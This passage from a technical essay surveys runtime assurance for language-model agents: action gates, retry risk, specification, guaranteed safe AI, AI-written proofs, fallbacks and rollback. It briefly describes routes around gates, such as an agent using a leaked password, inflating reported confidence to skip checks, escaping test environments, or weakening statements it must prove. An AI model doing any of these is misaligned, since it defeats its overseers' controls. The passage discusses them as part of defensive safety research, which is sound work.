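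| Tether | Coding agents | Blocked 344 of 344 attacks in scope | Blocked 4.7% of harmless runs; tracing slows commands considerably |
| Voting language models | Changes to cloud systems | Unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% to 0.3% | 1.45 to 4.12 seconds per decision |

A gate can disrupt the agent's work much more than this. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a runtime check blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but the agents turned to other unsafe actions. In most settings, they finished fewer than 5 percent of their tasks correctly and without a violation. Both that study and the one by Kamath and colleagues used versions of the same customer-service benchmark. The results may differ because Agent-C blocks every forbidden call and steers the model towards a permitted one.

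### Why a low error rate is not enough

An agent can try again after a refusal. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 5 percent of harmful proposals, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* harmful proposals gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40 percent for ten tries and 92 percent for fifty. The agent needs no bad intentions for this to happen, because trying several options is how agents normally work. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, use this example to show that an error rate per proposal is the wrong thing to certify.

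How much retrying raises the risk depends on how the gate's errors are related. If the gate makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none, retrying doesn't raise the risk. If its errors never coincide, the risk after ten tries is 50 percent. The voting gate's 0.3 percent risk would rise to 26 percent after 100 independent tries.

Wan and colleagues address this by certifying the whole set of allowed actions before the model proposes one. They call an action viable if it keeps the system within its safety requirements and leaves the fallback able to take over. The gate's set is sound if every action in it is viable. The method therefore has to control the probability that the set contains even one action that isn't viable.

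This is a much stricter requirement. Suppose that none of the company's 40 servers is safe to delete, and the gate has an independent 1 percent chance of clearing each one. The chance that it clears at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percent. To guarantee that this chance is at most 1 percent, whether or not the errors are independent, the error rate for each server would have to be at most 0.025 percent.

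Wan and colleagues prove in the first part of their theorem that, for the worst possible model, the probability of executing a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the set is unsound. If the system executes a non-viable proposal, that proposal must have been in the set, so the set was unsound. If the set is unsound, a model that knows everything about the system can find a non-viable action in it and propose that action. So no gate can guarantee a lower risk for every model.

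The second part covers a whole run of *T* steps. Let *α*ₜ be an upper limit on the probability that the set is unsound at step *t*, whatever has happened before. Let *η* be the probability that the design-time safety argument fails, for instance because the fallback doesn't work as its designers assumed. Then

P(violation) ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*_T + *η*.

If every set is sound and the design-time argument holds, the system executes either a viable action or the fallback at each step and stays safe, as in the Simplex proof. A violation therefore requires at least one set to be unsound or the design-time argument to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these individual failures.

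The bound contains no term for the model, so it stays the same if a developer retrains the model or replaces it mid-run. A worse model will have more of its proposals refused and finish fewer tasks. The theorem doesn't show that sound sets are necessary for safety, since an action that nobody can certify may still be harmless.

Over a long run, adding up the risk of each action can make the bound useless. If each action carries a risk of 0.0001, the bound for 10,000 actions is 1, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total below 1 percent, the risk per action would have to be below one in a million. Demonstrating that by testing would take about three million independent decisions without an error.

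A deterministic gate can avoid the sum. Wan and colleagues have the gate keep a list of all the states that the evidence can't rule out, and allow only actions that are viable in every one of them. If it does this by fixed computation, the admission step adds no risk of its own, and the bound becomes

P(violation) ≤ *Γ* + *η*,

where *Γ* is the probability that the true state is ever missing from the list during the run. The server agent's deletion rule can work this way, because "every server with a fresh backup and an approval" defines a set of permitted calls before the model proposes anything. Agent-C's solver and Tether's policy also apply fixed rules. However often the model retries, the same call with the same facts gets the same answer.

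The remaining risk is then that the facts are wrong. If every backup record has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of being wrong, the errors add up over a long run just as before. *Γ* stays small only if one guarantee covers all the records, for example because a single, thoroughly verified backup system produces them.

The gate must also not let the model's unverified claims add actions to the allowed set, though it can safely let the model's suggestions remove them. If the gate skips a check whenever the model reports high confidence, a model can bypass the check by always reporting high confidence. VeriGuard has a similar weakness if it extracts an approval from text that the agent wrote.

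### When two states look the same

A sound set is possible only if the gate has enough information. The outdated label and the lack of traffic made the invoice server look just like an empty test server. Wan and colleagues prove that whenever an action is safe in one of two states but not in the other,

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Here *α* is the gate's permitted risk of an unsound set when the server holds the invoices, and *β* is the probability that the gate refuses to delete the server when it is empty. *δ* measures how well the evidence separates these two cases. It is the largest difference between the cases in the probability of any observation or combination of observations. It is 0 if every observation is equally likely in both cases and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

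The proof starts with the case where the server holds the invoices. The gate then allows its deletion with probability at most *α*. When the server is empty, the evidence differs from the first case by at most *δ*, so the gate allows the deletion with probability at most *α* + *δ*. With *δ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.01, the gate allows the deletion of an empty server at most 11 percent of the time. If the label and the traffic are its only evidence, *δ* is 0 and the limit is 1 percent. A better model behind the gate would not change either limit.

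Better evidence can help, but sometimes by less than the formula allows. Suppose a scan finds the invoices on 90 percent of the servers that hold them and never raises a false alarm. Then *δ* is 0.9, and the formula's upper limit is 91 percent of safe deletions allowed. But the scan misses 10 percent of the servers with invoices, so to keep *α* at 0.01 the gate can allow a deletion after only one clean scan in ten. A second, independent scan would reduce the misses to 1 percent, and the gate could then allow every deletion after two clean scans. But if both scans fail on encrypted disks, the second adds nothing for those servers.

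Wan and colleagues list three ways to stay safe when the evidence doesn't settle which state the system is in. Engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by keeping all invoices in an account that the agent can't reach. The gate can allow only actions that are safe in both states, such as copying the disk, or it can hand control to a fallback, if there is one.

### No way around the gate

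The theorem assumes that the gate is the model's only route to the plant, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass assumption. If the agent can reach the plant directly with probability *p*, and would take a harmful action in a fraction *r* of those cases, the risk is at least *pr*, however good the gate is. For the cloud-server agent, an administrator's password left in a file would be enough to bypass the gate.

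NVIDIA addresses this problem by giving each OpenShell sandbox a supervisor that enforces the policy from outside the programs the agent runs. The supervisor keeps the real passwords and keys and inserts them into a request only after the request passes its checks. If the agent writes its own script to delete a server, the script has no valid key unless it goes through the supervisor. Tether blocks certain fast methods of moving data that its tracing would miss, but Sistla and colleagues assume that the agent can't break out of the sandbox or exploit a flaw in the core of the operating system.

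A proof about a gate's rules doesn't cover actions taken outside the environment the gate controls, so the assumption that an agent will stay inside that environment needs separate evidence. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments.

The theorem also assumes a single gate, and several gates can fail together even if each applies its rules correctly. Suppose one gate controls the company's servers and another controls its backups. The agent asks to delete a server and its backup at the same moment. The first gate allows the server's deletion because a fresh backup exists, and the second allows the backup's deletion because the server still exists, so both copies of the data are lost. One remedy is to send both kinds of request through a single gate that finishes each request and updates its records before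 considering the next.

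## Can an agent's world be modelled and its safety specified?

Even a gate with faultless logic depends on its records of the company's servers and on a rule about which actions are harmful. The safety proofs for cars and aircraft need the same two kinds of input, a model of the controlled system and a definition of failure. Both take only a few lines for the braking car, but how to write either one for an agent that reads websites and deals with people is an unsolved research problem.

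### Which parts of the world follow exact rules?

The car's model is an equation with a few uncertain numbers, such as the braking strength, and engineers can give each one a range. Nobody can put a range on the agent's disturbances, which include the next email from a customer, a redesigned website and the behaviour of other companies' agents. An analyst can assume that people and websites might do anything, which is sound, but can then prove only properties that hold whatever they do.

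Some useful properties do hold in that sense, because parts of the agent's world are software with exact rules.

| Part of the agent's world | What the rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Which accounts can read or change a file | Whether the contents are correct |
| Database transactions | Either all the changes in a group take effect or none do | Whether they were the right changes |
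| Network rules | Which machines a program can contact | What those machines do with the data |
| Backup records | When a backup job finished | Whether the backup holds what the company will need |
| Approvals | Which employee's account approved a request | Whether the employee understood it |
| Emails and web pages | Their format | Whether they are true, and what their authors will do next |

The company can therefore prove that the agent's account has no access to the backup store, but it can't prove that nobody will need the data on a deleted server.

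Even where exact rules exist, someone has to describe them accurately. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of the same data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, recommend translating the code mechanically. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, which catches some errors but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

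A model of the agent's world also has to match things outside the computer. Zheng and colleagues recommend symbolic world models, which list objects, their properties and their relations in a form that other programs can check. For the cloud account, the list might give each server's owner, data and latest backup. Zheng and colleagues warn that in open environments the link between such entries and reality is often incomplete, so the software should report "unknown" when evidence is missing or contradictory. This rule would not have protected the invoice server, because its outdated label and lack of traffic were consistent with each other.

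### How can a proved rule allow harm?

A computer needs only the positions of two aircraft to check whether they are 500 feet apart, but checking "do not deceive" requires knowing what the agent has evidence for and what its listener will conclude. Suppose the agent tells a manager that last night's backup finished, when the agent's records show that the backup is empty. A rule against false statements would allow this because the backup did finish, even though the manager will probably draw a false conclusion.

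Whether an agent obeys the rule "Do not help build a weapon" depends on what a stranger does later, because the same explanation of a chemical reaction can help a student or a poisoner. A list of forbidden substances would be precise enough for a proof, but the proof wouldn't cover any substance missing from the list. Making the list broad enough to cover every dangerous substance would block much of ordinary chemistry.

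The cloud-server agent's rule, which requires a fresh backup and an employee's approval before a deletion, seems closer to the 500-foot rule. Suppose engineers have proved that the gate always enforces it. To save storage, the agent replaces every scanned invoice with a one-line summary. The gate allows this because it is an edit, not a deletion. That night the backup system copies the summaries over its only earlier backup. The original invoices no longer exist, although the agent never broke the rule.

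The company could instead define failure by its outcome, and require that every invoice that existed yesterday can still be retrieved, unchanged, from an account the agent can't alter. This covers deletion, overwriting and methods nobody has thought of. But it would also forbid erasing a customer's records even when the law requires it, and it wouldn't stop the agent from shrinking the web server until the shop crashes on a busy day.

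Most companies write their policies in ordinary language, so someone also has to translate them into a formal one. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. The test was narrow, and newer models may do much better. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for most of their main claims as very uncertain.

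A proof can be valid even if the statement it proves was mistranslated. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus cite, a language model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model made *x* a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. A rule protecting every server of type "production" would likewise protect nothing if the company's records used the word "prod". Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. They also cite an agent that wrote 89.5 percent of its mathematical statements in a form the computer accepted, but only 60.5 percent with the intended meaning.

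### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The best-known plan for supplying both inputs is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed it as a family of methods with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
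- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Because the world is uncertain, the certificate can be a limit on probability. If 𝓜 is the set of world models that the evidence leaves open and *φ* is the specification, the verifier might show that

for every *M* in 𝓜: P_*M*(the system violates *φ*) ≤ *ε*.

The verifier can check a plan or program that a huge neural network has written, instead of analysing the network itself. The server agent, for example, could write a script for moving data to cheaper disks, and the verifier could prove that no run of the script removes the last copy of a file. That proof would need a model of the cloud provider's interface but not of the agent.

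Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed published case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs require complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have none that a verifier could use for the threats people worry about. Engineers would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. He therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model of its effects in every human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models soon enough to help.

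Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach is broader than applying today's formal verification to neural networks, and that its guarantees can be probabilistic. The proposal itself describes every guarantee as relative to a world model, like the guarantee engineers give when they certify a bridge. The model can leave out details that don't affect the specification and allow for the worst case where knowledge is lacking.

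This reply works where the worst case has a useful limit, such as the minimum strength of a car's brakes or the maximum load on a power line. It is weaker for people. If the model allows an employee to approve anything, no proof can rely on the employee's judgment. If it assumes that employees read requests carefully, the guarantee fails whenever one doesn't. Dickson's objection therefore weakens guarantees about deception or biological weapons much more than guarantees about a cloud account.

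The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines that Dalrymple set up. Other supporters have concentrated on software. Signal Shot, a project of fellow co-author Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, begins by verifying the protocols behind the messaging app Signal. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes the project's goal as a machine-checked proof of Signal's whole messaging stack. By late 2026, AI had also advanced the third component, the verifier, most clearly in software.

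### What have AI-written proofs established?

Proofs about software used to take years of expert work. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Verifying it took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

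The project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library.

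"Never crash" is a convenient specification because it applies to almost any program, so nobody has to define what each library is for. But a compression library that turned every file into an empty one could satisfy it. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to its published standard. This was possible because people had written the standard decades earlier.

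Google DeepMind's work on Signal, published in November 2026, had a more demanding specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how AI agents proved properties of compiled code from libsignal, Signal's core library. The proofs cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the encryption keys. They establish four properties:

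- Handshake secrecy keeps the first shared key from an attacker.
- Authentication ensures that each person is talking to the right partner.
- Forward secrecy protects past messages if someone steals the current keys.
- Post-compromise security lets a conversation become secure again after such a theft.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) emphasises that the proofs go down to individual machine instructions. Earlier proofs could show that a protocol's design was secure, but a programming error could still make it insecure in practice. Chaudhuri and colleagues report the first proofs to connect such security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

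EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the verified program is a harness, a small program that exercises the library. It covers conversations between two people. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the proof leaves out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels (leaks through clues such as timing). An attacker who takes over the phone can still read the messages.

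The difficulty has moved from writing proofs to specifying security and modelling the processor. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean checked every one. The proof depends on about 26,000 further lines, which contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. Lean can't check whether the specifications match what Signal's users need, or whether the description matches what the processor does. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification, so the proving agents couldn't make their task easier by changing what they had to prove.

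A program can still have errors outside the part that was proved correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an investigation that ran a Lean-verified program 105 million times. The investigator found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs, both in places that the proofs didn't cover.

DeepMind also had cryptographers' definitions of secrecy and authentication to work from. Most software has no such definitions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs break implicit rules about how a program should behave and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Making proofs easier to produce won't reveal these bugs until someone writes the rules down.

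For agents, the most immediate use of formal verification is to check the software around the model. Engineers could now try to prove that the gate's code is correct, or that Tether correctly translates system calls into abstract actions, using code its developers had only tested. Neither proof would establish whether 24 hours is the right age limit for a backup.

### Would three layers of certification be enough?

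Some of what matters can't be proved this way, so one proposal uses probabilities instead. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests certifying an agent's intent, operating conditions and execution separately. Its example is a robot in a care home that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

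1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that breaks policy, such as entering a room during rest hours, or that leaves out part of the request.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is inside its operational design domain. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer removes that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it imposes a speed limit.
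3. The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and uses a barrier certificate to limit the force of its arm.

Each layer's guarantee serves as an assumption for the next layer. For example, the functional layer's guarantee of no collision depends partly on the speed limit.

In road transport, an operational design domain mostly describes physical surroundings, sensor conditions and context such as the time of day. Bensalem and colleagues add authorisation and social norms. For the server agent, the domain might require a supported cloud provider, up-to-date backup records, no migration in progress and an employee on duty. The same layer also sets which tools the agent may use and how long it may continue before a check. A company could test most of these conditions automatically.

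Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks. The first layer's guarantee holds in 990 of them. The second layer's guarantee also holds in 980 of those 990, and the third's in 975 of those 980. The probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = *p*_U × *p*_O|U × *p*_F|OU = 990/1,000 × 980/990 × 975/980 = 0.975,

where each factor counts only the tasks in which the earlier guarantees held. No assumption of independence is needed. If the company knows only how often each layer succeeds overall, it can use a weaker bound:

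P(safe) ≥ *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2.

With 99 percent for each layer, this gives 97 percent, because in the worst case the three sets of failures never overlap. Each layer covers a different kind of failure, so improving one can't make up for a gap in another.

Bensalem and colleagues give another lower bound on the probability of safety, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. This formula is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose the layers share a language model and never fail except when one fault makes all three fail, which happens in 1 percent of tasks. The true probability of safety is 99 percent, but the formula gives 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 = 1. Subtracting the probability that all three fail together corrects it. The error matters because layers that share a model are likely to fail together.

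Estimating the probabilities is harder than combining them. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistics for independent samples don't apply, and a new model requires new estimates. Wan and colleagues' bound for a gate has no term for the model, so it doesn't need new estimates when the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a target for certification that can't yet be used as certificates.

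They also argue that fewer than three layers can't be enough, because the three kinds of safety depend on information that arrives at different times. The user's request is available before the robot looks around, the state of the corridor only after it looks, and the robot's actual path only once it moves. They conclude that a design with fewer stages must either miss something or, in the words of their proposition, "implicitly reconstruct the three-stage structure" inside a single component.

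That last clause makes the claim hard to refute, because any single program that performs all the checks in the right order counts as three layers. The proof also requires the intent check to finish before the system observes the world, on the grounds that an unauthorised plan might otherwise already be under way. But a gate can read the backup records first and still block every action until it has checked everything. For the server agent, whether a deletion is authorised depends on the state of the backup, so one check just before the deletion is better than an earlier check of the plan alone.

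The third layer may also add little in software. The proof assumes that execution can fail even when the operating conditions are right, as when a robot's arm slips. A database transaction either takes effect completely or not at all, so once a gate approves the right transaction, there is no partly completed action to control. Separate layers make a system easier to audit, since an investigator can see which check failed. The argument establishes that each check can run only once its evidence is available, but for many software actions a single gate can meet that requirement.

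## Is there a verified fallback for a language-model agent?

A gate can refuse an action, but the refusal leaves the company's servers, files and customers in whatever state the agent's earlier actions produced. In a Simplex architecture, the fallback controller takes over at this point. For the car driving towards a wall, the fallback is a single command, full braking, and it meets four conditions:

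- It is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely.
- Engineers have proved that it avoids failure, given their model of the car.
- It acts before a crash becomes unavoidable.
- It is safe from every state that the decision module lets the car enter.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such safety concepts to controllers driven by language. Software engineers also use the word "fallback" for much weaker safeguards. The planner in *Soteria* (2026) tries to verify an agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tool, and if it can't, it uses the strongest partly verified plan. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) warns of fallback modes that quietly relax policy enforcement while the service appears healthy.

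### When is it safe to stop?

The simplest candidate is stopping the agent. The harness only has to block the agent's next call, which takes no time and requires no proof about the model. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that had to calculate an average profit from a file. It found the right answer early, then repeated the same calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. Ending the run early would have done no harm, because the agent had only read the file.

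Stopping is unsafe if the plant keeps moving by itself, as a real car would have in ReGuard's comparison with a stop-only guardrail. It is also unsafe if an earlier action needs a later one to complete it. For example, a trading agent might buy $500,000 of shares and plan to sell matching futures a second later to offset any fall in price. If the gate stops the agent in between, a 4 percent fall costs the company $20,000. Similarly, if the cloud-server agent renames a column in the order database and is stopped before it updates the web shop to match, every new order fails.

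If the fallback is to stop, the gate can therefore allow only actions that leave the system in a state where stopping is safe. Engineers can sometimes arrange this by combining several steps into one database transaction. Some exchanges likewise accept two linked trades as one order.

Waiting can also be the right decision in an industrial plant. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the advice that language models give to plant operators, and counts holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. It also simulates the consequences over a period that the model can't shorten, so it can detect a delay that lets a reactor overheat. But Misra and colleagues state that ADMITBench doesn't inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. It judges one recorded proposal at a time and never takes control of a plant.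 A pass shows only that a "hold" is acceptable in that case, whereas a Simplex fallback has to be safe from every state the decision module allows.

### Undoing what the agent did

If stopping leaves a bad state behind, the system could return to an earlier one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Deleting text from the agent's context always reverses what it knows, but only some of its changes to the world can be reversed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the context and the agent's environment to a checkpoint, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. Checkpoint tools can restore files and running programs in a sandbox but not another company's computers, so *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) excludes checkpoints from its comparison of recovery methods for cloud and payment services.

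*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring a state exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The last requirement rules out recalling a message or a leaked secret. Deleting a message doesn't remove it from the reader's memory. If an agent publishes a database password, the company can change it but can't retrieve data a stranger has already copied.

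Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits. Deleting a table that the agent had created could remove a row that someone else had since added to it, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class and 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. These labels are drafts. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the new ratings that differed were stricter.

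Delaying an action avoids the need to undo it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does for a whole task what Tether does for a single command. It holds the agent's file changes in a shadow copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox, then checks everything together at the end and either releases or discards all of it. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message derives from the secret. Cordon caught all 45 workflows that broke a policy in this or other ways, and rolling back took about 4 milliseconds.

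Before the release, discarding the work is a fallback that engineers could verify. Afterward, Cordon can roll back only local changes. Some tasks also can't leave the release until the end. For example, an agent can't get a price from a supplier while its question is still in the outbox.

When an action has already had effects outside the system, the usual remedy is a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. *Atomix* (2026) adds compensation and protection against duplicates to agents' tool calls. *STRATUS* describes agents that repair failures in cloud services and can undo a repair that makes matters worse before trying another. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that rollback of external effects is rarer still. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for such practices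 comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Tool calls that fail halfway

Compensation works only if the agent knows which of its actions took effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined cases where the agent may not know this. Trofimov and Novikov replayed recorded runs in which agents wrote code to operate simulated applications, and looked for blocks of code that had failed partway. For example, a block might add a product to a cart and create an address, then fail before placing the order. The agent would see an error, rewrite the code and run it again.

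In 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent the whole collection, the rate was about one in four. Twenty of the 30 repeated an earlier effect, four deleted something unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases came from a shopping application and many from older models, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

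Blocking repeated calls would help only partly. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that it could have stopped all the harmful changes in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. But it would also have blocked necessary calls in 30 runs, for example when an agent had emptied the cart and needed to add the same product again.

Sah and colleagues deliberately caused failures at three moments. The table shows how often two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered on four workflows, counting only runs where the same agent succeeded when no failure was introduced. An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

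| Method | Failure before the change | Failure during the change | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the state, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Idempotency keys are a good technical solution to lost confirmations. When Sah and colleagues made every simulated service honour them, recovery on their full set of 12 workflows rose from 33 to 97 percent. Failures in the middle of a change are harder. Checking first solved the cloud workflow, because the agent could see that the new service was already running, but it failed on the other three. Git, which tracks versions of code, had left a lock file that blocked further work. A storage service didn't show the half-finished upload. A database migration had created some tables but not recorded them in its catalogue. Even when the agent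 can see the problem, it needs a permitted action that repairs it.

Checking before a retry may matter more than the retry itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a simulated task that includes sending one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, checking before each retry cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72 to 20 percent. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and then stopped did about as well as one that checked and retried.

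These results make the fourth condition for a verified fallback much harder to meet. The recovery procedure must be safe when started from any partly completed state that a permitted call can leave behind, as well as from the states before and after the call.

### Handing over to a person

When a company has an employee take over from an agent, it reverses the roles in Auto GCAS, where a program takes over from a pilot. No one can verify how the employee will respond, so the handover is only as safe as the state the system stays in while it waits for them.

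Waiting does little harm if the agent asks for approval before it starts something, but more if the employee has to take over halfway. If the renamed column has broken the web shop, which takes 200 orders an hour, the company loses 50 orders in the 15 minutes an engineer needs to respond.

Requests can also arrive faster than people can read them. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, and the rules triggered 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run. A company with 1,000 such tasks a day would get nearly 1,600 requests, which would take more than 50 hours of work a day to review at two minutes each. *STRATUS* gives a similar reason for automating repairs, since teams that rely on people can hardly keep up with the scale of modern clouds.

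A person who answers an approval prompt quickly may also answer it badly. Chen and colleagues point out that a prompt for a single tool call rarely shows where the data came from, which other effects are pending or what a rollback would undo. In their example, the employee would see an ordinary message to colleagues, with no sign that it derives from a secret key.

A smaller, more trusted language model could respond faster than a person and might be more predictable than the original agent, but nobody has verified it either.

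### Conventional programs as fallbacks

Conventional programs can meet all four conditions if someone has written one for the task. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering and operations that gives learned models no final authority. The models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits, and a conventional program such as a physics solver decides. Grosvenor and colleagues present this as a Simplex architecture, with the rules engine as the decision module. Language models only translate people's requests into structured commands and help people review evidence. Zheng and colleagues likewise propose that foundation models assist a machine's control system rather than control the machine directly.

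In one application, GURU sets up simulations of airflow around an aircraft. On aircraft shapes it hadn't seen before, the share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent over 100 attempts. The 26 failures endangered nobody, because rejecting a simulation is always safe. The solver checks results here and has no physical system to bring to safety. In air traffic, GURU's conventional component can be an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft, which is closer to a Simplex fallback because it supplies a manoeuvre. But Grosvenor and colleagues call these programs validated, which usually means that engineers have compared their results with measurements, a weaker guarantee than a proof.

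*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows what can happen when a fallback lacks a proof. Tsai and Hariri gave simulated cars faulty instructions that could make them miss a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which checked only whether the driving was safe, detected none of these faults, and 44 percent of missions succeeded. Tsai and Hariri's monitor also predicts whether the car can still complete its mission and, if it can't, switches to a fallback that follows the lane and slows down.

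Mission success rose to 73 percent. As with collisions, looking further ahead helped. In a separate test, the success rate was 52 percent when the monitor predicted one step and 72 percent when it predicted four. In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback took over but didn't save the mission. In 24 of them, the car also broke the limits for safe driving, such as its minimum distance from other vehicles. The monitor had let the car enter states where slowing down wasn't enough. With a verified fallback, engineers would have had to find those states first and make the monitor avoid them.

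### A recovery rule for the cloud-server agent

For the cloud-server agent, the fallback could be a fixed recovery program that restores servers from snapshots, which are saved copies of their disks. Suppose the company can do without any of its 25 internal servers for up to four hours after someone needs it. An employee reports a missing server within 30 minutes, and the program takes 20 minutes to restore each one. If people need *k* deleted servers at the same time, the last one is back after

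30 + 20*k* minutes.

This stays within 240 minutes for up to ten servers. A state is therefore recoverable if at most ten servers are missing and each has a snapshot, stored where the agent can't change it. Call the set of these states *R*. The gate's rule is

allow action *a* in state *s* only if Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*,

where Post(*s*, *a*) contains every state that the action might leave behind, including partly completed ones. Before a deletion, the gate takes a snapshot and restores it on a spare machine to test it. The reversal is then ready before the action starts, like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex.

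The gate blocks the eleventh deletion, just as the decision module makes the car brake while it still has room to stop. The agent could instead shut servers down and keep their disks. If restarting a server takes two minutes, all 25 can be running again within 80 minutes, so the limit of ten no longer applies. The company saves less, because it still pays for the disks.

This rule also protects the mislabelled invoice server. The gate still can't distinguish it from an empty test server, but it no longer has to, because deleting either one is reversible. However, the snapshot must last until someone notices the loss. A snapshot that expires after 30 days won't help if nobody looks for the invoices until the next tax return.

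The price is that the agent can't do several other useful things.

| Useful action | Available reversal | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down an idle internal server and keep its disk | Restart it | Allow |
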